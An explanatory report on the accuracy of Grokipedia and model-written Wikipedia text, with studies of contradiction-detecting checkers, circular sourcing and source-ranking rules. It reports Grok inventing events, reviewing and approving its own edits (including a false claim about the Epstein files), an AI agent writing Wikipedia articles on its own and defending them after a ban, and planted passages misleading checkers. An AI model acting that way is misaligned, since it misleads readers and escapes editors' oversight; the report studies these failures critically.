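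The gap between 11.7% and 0.9% exaggerates the difference in judgement about sources. Grokipedia's articles are longer and contain about twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Per citation, blacklisted sites were nearly four times as common across the whole of Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Using Wikipedia's blacklist also favours Wikipedia, because its editors try to avoid the sites on it. The last row, which doesn't depend on that list, shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations, and a poor source can still be right about a particular fact.

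Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia's citations to publicly shared conversations with Grok. The entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one that began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply included a statement about a food contamination scandal, which the entry repeats, and ended with a warning that some of the material was speculative. A checker that opened the citation would find the statement there and pass it, although the evidence is just an earlier answer from the same chatbot.

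In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) looked for Grokipedia matches to the 20,000 most-edited pages on the English Wikipedia and found 17,790 usable ones. The pairs fell into two groups, near-copies and articles that differed sharply. The second group made up 66% of the total, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,662 words, compared with 6,280 for Wikipedia's, but had 21 references per thousand words, compared with 35. Yasseri and Mohammadi point out that these measures, which cover form and wording, cannot detect a false claim.

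Journalists have checked accuracy directly, but in far fewer articles. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) reviewed entries and found that most of the problems were in text that Grok had added. The entry on the Canadian singer Feist followed Wikipedia's text but added that her father had died in May 2021, citing a ranking of Canadian rock songs published in 2017, when he was still alive. A checker that opened the citation would easily catch this, and comparing the two dates alone would be enough to reject the source.

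Other entries were missing Wikipedia's references. The entry titled "Monday" was a 96% match for Wikipedia's article, which listed 22 references, but the entry cited only Wikipedia. PolitiFact doesn't report how many entries it reviewed or how many had no problems, so its findings don't give an error rate. It also had to withdraw one example, because the first version of its review wrongly said that Grokipedia had made an error about the order in which the Nobel prizes are presented.

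The Journal, an Irish news site, found plenty of Grokipedia articles on neutral subjects with no apparent bias or misinformation. But it also found that Grokipedia's sources on immigration ranged from professional fact-checks to Facebook posts by far-right figures.

### Political slant

Musk presented Grokipedia as a corrective to left-wing bias on Wikipedia. In the Dublin comparison, the articles that differed most from Wikipedia cited more right-leaning news outlets, mainly on politics, history and religion, though their sources still leaned left overall. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 article pairs, summarises two smaller studies of political framing, which found that both encyclopedias mostly used left-leaning framings and that Grokipedia was consistently but modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

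Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians. They used a classifier that estimates, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They measured a biography's lean by averaging the difference between the two probabilities across its sentences. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans and 53% of 590 Democrats. The average lean of the Democrats' biographies was nearly the same in both encyclopedias.

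Party mattered less than ideology. Koch and Posztos matched 1,022 politicians with a standard left-to-right score based on their votes in Congress. As that score moved to the right, so did the lean of the biographies, about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies therefore leaned further right for the most conservative politicians and further left for the most liberal ones, on top of a general shift to the right. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no clear extra shift. One possible explanation is that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

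The classifier cannot distinguish taking sides from describing a politician's positions at greater length, so part of this pattern may be harmless. One example does look like framing. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in April 2019. Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The slant comes from putting DeWine's views and the law together, so a claim-by-claim checker would miss it. The checker would split the sentence into a claim about each, find support for both, and pass them.

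### An entry checked by its subject

Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, has two entries on Grokipedia. He reviews both in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), published in November. He is well placed to check them because he knows things about his life that no reference source contains, but one person's life is a very small sample.

Adair found 32 errors in the 5,600-word entry titled "Bill Adair (journalist)". Only seven were inventions with no apparent basis, such as an award from Manhattan College. He gave up counting the errors in the other entry, "Bill Adair", which merges him with Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. The merged biography describes a man who spent 19 years in minor league baseball, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then went to university, created PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer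 Prize.

These are the likely results if a checker of the kind described earlier took the two entries one claim at a time:

| Content | Problem | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adair won an award from Manhattan College | Invented | Insufficient evidence, so caught only if the system flags unsupported claims |
| PolitiFact began by checking the race for mayor of Tampa | Invented | Refuted, if the search finds an account of the site's launch |
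| Bill Adair managed the White Sox in 1970 | True, but of the baseball man | Supported |
| Bill Adair created PolitiFact | True, but of the journalist | Supported |
| PolitiFact's rating scale, explained eight times | Repetition | Supported eight times |

The merged biography is the hardest case because most of its claims are true of someone called Bill Adair. Splitting it into separate claims makes the problem worse, because replacing "he" with "Bill Adair" removes the one false implication, that all the claims are about the same man. A search for the White Sox claim finds baseball records, a search for the PolitiFact claim finds pages about journalism, and nothing prompts the checker to compare them.

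To catch the error, a checker can add a step that identifies which person the article is about, then test every claim against evidence about that person. Comparing dates would also have worked here, since the baseball manager died five years before PolitiFact began. Comparing the whole article with the Wikipedia page on its subject, as Saeed and Razniewski did, also ties the claims to one person, as long as the search picks the right page.

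Adair's count also suggests that automatic audits miss many errors. He found 32 in 5,600 words, so even if the article contains as many as 400 separate claims, 8% of them are wrong. In LLMpedia's audit, 1.8% of Grokipedia's claims were refuted by Wikipedia. That audit covered much more prominent subjects, which may explain some of the difference. But Wikipedia's article on Adair is only 700 words, so it could contradict just a fraction of the claims in Grokipedia's article about him.

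Invented events are particularly hard to correct. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026), *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage reports that the basic facts in his entry were accurate, but that the entry also described a *Times* article he had never written and an attack on it in *National Review* that had never appeared. His follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), explains that a wrong date for Pearl Harbor can be corrected with a source that gives the right one, but no source states that a particular article was never published.

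Savage looked for a detail that a source could contradict. The imaginary dispute, set in July and early August 2020, was about quotations from a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement. He suggested resubmitting the correction with a Justice Department press release that gave the date of the agreement. When a checker finds no evidence for an event, it could similarly work out what else would have to be true if the event had happened, and search for that.

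Adair also praised Grokipedia's articles for including content and context that Wikipedia lacked, taken from obscure parts of the internet, and he thinks a model can add balance where an article needs it. He found no errors in Wikipedia's short article about him, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events, gave too little weight to important ones and contained no criticism of his work. A claim-by-claim checker would miss these problems and give the article a perfect score. Although he would give Grok's writing a D, Adair advises Wikipedia's editors to use AI to find material.

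### Grok's edits and the halt in updates

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes, which Grok approves or rejects. Grok also suggests changes itself, and its suggestions made up more than three-quarters of the total by early 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok approved about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

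Grok rejects a third of its own proposed edits, but this doesn't show how carefully it checks facts, because it also rejects edits for reasons other than accuracy. For example, it decided that a congresswoman's refusal to appear on a television programme was too minor to add, whether or not it was true. On 31 January 2026, it proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although files released the day before mentioned him several times. A model that reviews its own edits may well miss such a mistake.

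Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, compared with a typical wait of about three minutes before. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an uncontroversial edit saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested the same edit, and all the requests were still waiting for review.

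DiResta and Robertson then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits. They found no decisions from the previous three months and 13,002 suggestions still in the queue. To rule out that Grok was changing articles without recording it, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. None of the text had changed. Grokipedia had been approving 76.5% of factual updates before the halt, so spam doesn't explain why decisions stopped.

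Adair reports that updates resumed in late September. Koch and Posztos wrote in November that user edits had still not been reviewed since about April, but they relied on DiResta and Robertson's August report. So for five months, an article that was correct in April could become wrong and still carry a "Fact-checked by Grok" label, which makes the label's date as important as its verdict.

The record of edits is also unreliable. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten many articles on 14 March 2026, which broke the links between earlier suggestions and the passages they addressed. The log then relabelled approved edits as rejected. For example, ten edits made in launch week to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales were all once marked as approved. Nine are now marked as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes. Anyone who used the current log to measure how often Grok accepts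 corrections would get the wrong answer.

### Model-written text on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers have mostly resisted text written by models. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, announced a two-week trial of model-written summaries at the top of articles, for mobile readers who chose to see them. Editors objected that the summaries would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability, and the Foundation paused the trial the same month. Accounts differ on whether any readers had seen the summaries by then. The dispute did not establish how accurate the summaries were.

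The best evidence on accuracy comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that trains university students and others to write for Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English site. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes how it ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects model-written text. Pangram flagged 178 (6%), none from before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources.

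Invented sources were rarer than expected, appearing in only 7% of the flagged articles. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification, typically because plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that did not support them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. The link checker that Rao and colleagues built would have passed almost all of these citations.

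Wiki Education now runs Pangram on participants' edits almost as they make them. If it flags text in a live article, staff remove the text and ask the author to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph that supports it. The text may return if the author can do this. Many students insisted that they had written the text themselves, but when their instructors tried to verify it, many reached the same conclusion as Wiki Education's staff. Text that can't be verified has to be removed whoever wrote it, so staff don't need to settle who did.

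In the second half of 2025, 5% of participants had text flagged in live articles, compared with the 25% Wiki Education had expected from the earlier trend. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) reported that the flagged share of content in its student programme had fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% because it measures content rather than participants, and most flags concern drafts and exercises. The new training and warnings probably explain some of the decline, but there was no comparison group without them. Participants also receive an email whenever Pangram flags their work, so some may have learned to disguise model-written text. Wiki Education acknowledges that it has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

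By January 2026, English Wikipedia had a guideline against using language models to write new articles. In March 2026, its editors extended the guideline to adding any text from a chatbot, with exceptions for translation and minor copyediting.

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes a group called OKA whose translators had used Grok and other models. Editors decided not to ban the group's work, but they will block any of its translators who receive four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification. Like Wiki Education's procedure, this rule applies to unsupported claims and leaves the choice of tool to the translator. OKA switched from Grok to ChatGPT and Claude after an internal study found them more accurate.

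### How often human-written articles fail

Wiki Education checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged. In a Hacker News discussion that ColinWright (2026) started, one commenter objected that failed verification has always been rampant on Wikipedia and asked for the baseline rate. This is a good objection because, without a comparison, part of the failure rate could be due to inexperienced authors who would also have cited sources badly when writing in their own words.

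The WikiCrow experiment provides a rough baseline: sources failed to support 42 of the 146 cited statements from Wikipedia's gene articles, or 29%. At that rate, if failures were independent, an article with ten cited sentences would have a 97% chance of containing at least one failure. Wiki Education doesn't report how many bad citations an article needed to fail verification. If one was enough, it could be normal or even good for two-thirds of articles to fail.

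The finding that nearly every cited sentence failed is much harder to dismiss. If sentences failed independently at the rate for gene articles, about one article in 10,000 would have nine or more failures in ten sentences. The true figure must be higher, because an author who is careless with one citation will often be careless with the next. Still, it is unlikely that most human-written articles from these programmes are that bad. The objection weakens the headline figure of two-thirds, but there is still good reason to think that pasted chatbot text was worse.

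The other 2,900 articles would provide a proper baseline, since people from the same programmes wrote them for the same kinds of assignment. Reviewing a random 50 of them, without telling the reviewers which articles Pangram had flagged, would have taken less than a third of the time that staff spent on the 178.

The findings may also not apply to newer models. The flagged articles date from late 2022 to mid-2025, when many chatbots answered from memory and added citations afterwards. The best research agents that Wang and colleagues tested in December 2025 had a failure rate of about a third. This is close to the rate for the gene articles, although the two tests used different graders and standards. A system that reads a source before citing it should produce better text than Wiki Education found, but that text would still need checking.

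### Tools for checking sources

Editors can place a warning banner on an article that looks machine-written, but that judgement depends on one person's impression of the style. Pangram, an AI-text detector, makes the judgement more consistent. Both methods only select text for someone to check, without comparing claims with their sources, and they miss human-written sentences with bad citations.

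The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes a machine-learning system that researchers built to check citations and recommend better sources. Supporters see it as a way to extend the work of volunteers. Aleksandra Urman, a computational scientist at the University of Zurich, cautions that its value depends on how it is used and on what Wikipedia's community would find most useful. In July 2026, Wiki Education was still looking for an automatic way to compare claims with their sources across Wikipedia, and asked readers for ideas.

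Wikipedia's citations are a promising use for such a checker because bad ones seem to be common. Suppose 29% of cited sentences fail, as in the gene articles, and the checker has the detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% used in earlier examples. About 77% of the flags that volunteers followed up would then be right, compared with 47% when a tenth of claims are false. Wiki Education's manual review of 178 articles took half its staff a month, and all 3,078 would have taken about 17 months at that pace. The main obstacle is that many of Wikipedia's citations lead to printed books or paywalled journals, which the checker would have to leave to someone with access to them.

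## When the reference source itself is wrong

A checker that makes no mistakes of its own still repeats the mistakes in its reference source. In November 2024, Wikipedia's article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer listed his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. The article on Costa gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, so he turned 34 in 1936. Suppose a generator correctly writes that Costa was 34. A checker that retrieves the Niemeyer article will refute the claim, and a system that rewrites refuted claims will replace the right age with the wrong one. When a source has no article on a subject, the checker can report insufficient evidence, but an error in the source produces a confident verdict, and a reader who follows the citation will find that the cited article supports it.

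If a checker makes no mistakes, its source covers every claim, and it rewrites each refuted claim to match the source, the finished text will have the source's error rate. For example, if the source is wrong about 2% of the claims, a text that starts with 10% false claims improves to 2%, but one that starts with 1% worsens to 2%. Deleting refuted claims avoids this, because the only false claims left are those on which the generator and the source make the same mistake. However, it also removes true claims that the source wrongly contradicts. Either way, the quality of the source matters more as generators improve.

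### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Measuring Wikipedia's error rate is hard because someone has to establish the truth of each statement. Contradictions are easier to find, since both statements are in the encyclopedia. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built an agent called CLAIRE to look for them. (Semnani also led the work on WikiChat.)

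An ordinary checker can stop at the first passage that supports a claim. Take the claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became the first Duke of Châtellerault in 1492. A table in Wikipedia gave 1492 as the year the title was created, so the checker would return "supported". CLAIRE keeps searching after it finds support. The main text of the same article gave 1515, and François's biography showed that 1492 was the year of his birth. The agent works like this:

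1. GPT-4o splits a page into single facts.
2. The agent writes a search query for one fact and reads 15 passages or tables from across the encyclopedia.
3. Depending on what it finds, it searches again, gathers details that distinguish people or things with the same name, or asks the model to explain a technical term. It can take up to ten steps.
4. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the fact is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and shows the evidence to a person, who decides.

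Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 random facts from the 1 November 2024 English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as contradictions, and manual review confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, which would mean between 38 million and 122 million facts across the encyclopedia. The paper's abstract gives the rate as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, but with a sample this small, the cautious lower limit is 1.6%.

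The 3.3% counts facts that conflict with another page, so the true error rate could be lower or higher. Costa's birth date counts as inconsistent even though it is correct, because the Niemeyer article conflicts with it. If every contradiction paired one true statement with one false one, only about half of the inconsistent facts would be wrong. But the 3.3% leaves out errors that no other page contradicts, and there may be many of those, since a minor detail often appears on only one page.

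The paper also compares the share of facts that CLAIRE flagged in each subject, which was highest in history (17.7%) and lowest in mathematics (5.6%). Humans did not confirm these flags, and nearly half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were wrong. The subject rates are also hard to reconcile with that sample, because CLAIRE flagged 6.3% of it, yet nine of the ten subjects have rates above 9%.

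Wikipedia's contradictions carry over into the datasets that researchers build from it. In FEVEROUS, a dataset like FEVER that also uses tables as evidence, Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported conflict with another part of Wikipedia. For AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have a unique answer, the figure is 4.0%. On such claims, a checker would score better by stopping at the first supporting passage than by finding the contradicting page.

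### How well detectors find the contradictions

Semnani and colleagues built the WikiCollide dataset to test automatic detectors, using articles that Wikipedia's editors class as vital. GPT-4o split 10,000 short passages into 89,300 facts, and a simple filter kept the 1,880 most likely to conflict with something. Annotators then discarded almost half because the extracted fact didn't faithfully reflect the passage it came from. A system that skipped this check could report errors made while splitting the text as errors in Wikipedia.

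Of the 955 facts left, 331 (34.7%) were inconsistent. This share is high because the filter selected facts that were likely to be inconsistent. More than half of the contradictions concerned numbers, and 42% of those numbers were off by exactly one, often in a date or year. The "consistent" labels are less certain because annotators could not compare each fact with the whole encyclopedia. They had reviewed 21 passages on average without finding a conflict.

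The table shows how three systems using GPT-4o performed on the test half of the dataset. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one.

| System | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 75.1% |
| One search, then one verdict on all the passages | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| One search, then a verdict on each passage | 67.0% | 72.2% |
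| Always answering "consistent" | 59.0% | 50% |

CLAIRE's lead is small, and the annotators had seen its findings when they chose the labels, which may have favoured it. All the systems often confused people or things with the same name. CLAIRE also flagged rounded numbers, compared facts from different periods, and treated a Japanese album title and its English translation as a contradiction. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one would probably do better, but some of these cases are hard for people too. The annotators from outside the team, all with graduate degrees, spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact.

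CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors, with a median of 2,124 edits, each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article using CLAIRE as a browser extension. They spent another 30 minutes on a different article without it, using any search engine or chatbot they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident using it. The researchers had picked articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on an ordinary article could be smaller. With eight participants, the percentage is also very uncertain. The editors complained mainly about speed, false alarms and the interface.

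### Circular sourcing

Contradictions reveal errors only when some page still has the right answer. That becomes less likely if models write the pages and copy from one another. Suppose a model makes the familiar mistake about Vannevar Bush's birthplace:

1. The model writes that Bush was born in Chelsea, and the sentence goes into an online encyclopedia without review.
2. A chatbot searches the web for information about Bush, finds the encyclopedia and repeats the claim.
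3. Someone pastes the chatbot's answer into a blog post, and a machine-written news site rewrites the post.
4. A checker looks up the claim, finds three pages that agree, and counts them as three independent sources.
5. An editor who wants a reference for the original sentence finds the news site and cites it.

Circular sourcing can give an error a citation and several sources that seem independent but all trace back to one unchecked sentence. The loop can also be much shorter, as when Grokipedia's entry on Guy Verhofstadt cited a conversation with Grok.

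There is good evidence that model-written text enters reference works. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, a 2024 study, set two detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. They then flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian articles. Allowing for false alarms, at least 4% of the new English articles were probably model-written, and more if the detectors missed any. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the share as growing.

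Some reference articles are written by AI agents working on their own. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes one that wrote articles on subjects including Constitutional AI and scalable oversight before editors caught it. In a blog post, the agent defended its edits by saying they cited verifiable sources. But Wiki Education found that text can cite real sources without matching what they say.

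Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that English Wikipedia's guideline against adding chatbot text had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. But rules differ between language editions, so an error could enter an edition with looser rules and reach the English one through translation, which the guideline allows.

Wikipedia articles also cite model-written text. Next, a French news site, searches for French-language news sites that are mostly machine-written. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) reports that Next's list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026. *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (LaLIST, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 references and footnotes in Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of these sites.

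Volunteers planned to remove references to 31 of the sites in December 2026. At that rate of one site a day, removing references to all 2,187 would take about six years. The partners also want to block new sites before anyone can cite them.

Chatbots complete the circle when they cite such pages. News reports in January 2026 described chatbots citing Grokipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an October 2026 trade article for public relations firms (unrelated to the audit with the same main title), gives figures from Ahrefs, which sells search data. AI systems had cited Grokipedia 356,200 times and Wikipedia 24.9 million times, about 70 times as often. Grokipedia is therefore still a minor source, and a citation doesn't show that the chatbot repeated an error. The counts don't trace individual false claims around the circle, so they show that errors could spread this way but not how many do.

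The wider web has the same problem. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center analysis of 10,000 randomly sampled webpages, in which about one in ten pages collected in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's release, according to a Japanese summary of the study, *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査 「AIだらけ」リンクトインは100万人が「スロップ」通報* (kaztaira, 2026). Checkers need recent pages to verify recent claims, and those pages are the most likely to come from a model.

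### Outdated pages

A source can also be wrong because it is out of date. According to Techdirt, SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, while Grokipedia's updates were halted. If a generator wrote in July that SpaceX was a listed company, and the checker found a page that still described it as privately owned, the checker would mark the true claim as false.

The checker should compare the date of the page with the date of the event. A page last updated in April cannot refute a claim about June, so the checker should return "insufficient evidence", note that the source is too old, and search for a newer one. It should do the same for claims whose truth can change over time, such as who owns a company or holds an office, even if the generator gave no date.

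The opposite case is harder to notice because the generator and the source are out of date in the same way. A generator whose training data ended in 2025 might write that SpaceX is privately owned, and the old page would confirm it. The checker could avoid this by dating its verdict ("supported as of April 2026") and searching for later news before it passes any such claim.

### Sources that disagree

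Three Wikipedia articles in the 2024 snapshot gave different dates for the oldest deciphered sentence in Egyptian, which is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen. The article on hieroglyphs gave the 28th century BC, the article on writing gave the 28th or 27th, and a list of early written languages gave about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. A checker that read only one of these could support or refute a claim of "28th century BC", depending on which article its search returned first.

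The checker should return both dates with their sources and label the claim as disputed. If the system has to produce finished text, it can write "28th or 27th century BC", which is less precise but doesn't take a side without evidence. Costa's age, by contrast, can be calculated from his birth date, so the checker should accept the claim that he was 34 and report that one article is probably wrong.

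Some apparent disagreements are harmless. One Wikipedia article equated New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 with $2 in 2023, while another gave $1.70. WikiCollide's annotators did not count this as a contradiction, because the $2 could be a rounded figure. Treating every such difference as a dispute would make real disputes harder to find.

Sources can also disagree because someone has planted false passages. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ADMIT* that such passages can mislead checkers, including agents that write their own searches, even when the checkers also have credible evidence.

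### Rules for choosing sources

The most obvious remedy is to require several independent sources. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 3% of claims. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.09% of claims. If the second source copied a quarter of its statements from the first, that figure rises ninefold, to about 0.8%. A checker should therefore count pages with the same wording or the same underlying reference as one source. Wikipedia and Grokipedia often count as one source by this rule, since more than half of Grokipedia's original entries carried a notice that their text came from Wikipedia.

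Grokipedia may also influence Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) describes Leung and Strumpf's study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Articles with a counterpart on Grokipedia later received more human edits, especially when the two versions differed. Those edits may well have improved the articles, but they make later agreement between the two encyclopedias weaker evidence that a claim is correct.

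How many sources should have to agree is an open question. Arya and colleagues varied the number of articles that had to agree in their tests of RealTiCheck, but requiring more articles to agree does not ensure that they are independent.

There is better evidence for ranking sources. Restricting RealTiCheck to mainstream news raised its score by 5.9%. In Pew figures reported by kaztaira, only 0.8% of pages on .gov sites and 1% on .edu sites showed signs of AI writing, compared with 4.6% on .org sites and 9.4% on .com sites. LLMpedia's audit automatically trusted .gov, .edu and .org pages. The Pew figures support that rule for .gov and .edu, but less so for .org, since anyone can register a .org address. However, they measure AI writing rather than accuracy, and a government page written by a person can still be wrong.

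A ranking also has to be based on more than a site's appearance. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, asked seven chatbots about elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Lists of bad sites can help, but they go out of date quickly. Next adds dozens of sites to its list every week, so a checker using a list from early 2025 would miss most of the sites known now.

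Chatbots may already be moving towards better sources. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulator sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. But most answers to logged-out users involved no search, and better citations don't show that the answers became more accurate.

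Citation lists can also differ in the kinds of sources they include. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 matched pairs of heavily edited articles from Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited proportionally less academic work and journalism, and more user-generated content and publications by campaign groups and think tanks. The researchers stress that their categories don't measure reliability. The designer of a fact-checking agent could still use such categories to match sources to claims. For example, the agent might accept a company's own report as evidence of when a product launched, but not of whether it is safe.

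### Snapshots and tracing

A dated snapshot is a frozen copy of the reference source that lets other people repeat a check and see exactly what the checker read. Semnani and colleagues used one for this reason. Labels can go out of date when the source changes, as happened with WikiContradict, an earlier dataset that relied on warning tags Wikipedia's editors had placed on contradictions. By the time Semnani and colleagues examined the tagged cases, editors had fixed many of them.

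A snapshot of a reference source preserves its errors, including those that editors later correct. A copy from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would contain almost no chatbot text, so it is useful to compare with the current page on older facts. If the two disagree about an event in 1936, the checker has a reason to look at who changed the page and what source they cited. The old copy can't be used to check anything that happened after 2022.

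The most direct way to deal with circular sourcing is to trace a statement to its origin. The checker follows each citation back until it reaches a document whose author was in a position to know, such as a birth record for Bush's birthplace. In the circle described above, the citations from the blog and the news site would lead back to the encyclopedia and stop there, so none of the three sources would count as support.

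There is little direct evidence on tracing. SkillCheck's procedures included tracing quotations, but its accuracy gain is for all the procedures combined. Next had earlier given Wikipedia's volunteers a list of just over 800 suspect sites that articles cited, and Truong reports that the volunteers' checks found no false positives. This is encouraging for recognising bad origins, the first part of the job, but Next helped write the report, and the result does not show how many suspect sites Next missed.

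Tracing a citation to its source is still mostly manual work. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes a Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* with a model-written passage that cited real but off-topic German and French documents. The French one was about a different animal. One volunteer has built an AI tool to catch such mismatches, but a co-founder of the clean-up project acknowledges that it makes mistakes too. If a checker can't get past a paywall or reaches a printed book it can't read, it should report where it stopped.

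### Reporting disagreement

A checker can show the conflict between sources instead of choosing one of them. CLAIRE does this, and its trial with editors is the best evidence that people can use the results. But those editors were experienced, and their task was to find contradictions. Someone who only wants to know how old Costa was may have less patience with two answers.

DeVerna and colleagues' experiment suggested that an "unsure" verdict may make a false claim more believable. A checker that reports disagreement should therefore show what each source states and how old it is, not just label the claim "disputed". It also needs a way to screen its reports for false alarms. Nearly half of the conflicts that CLAIRE flagged in the random sample were not real conflicts, and showing all of them to readers would cast doubt on a lot of correct text.
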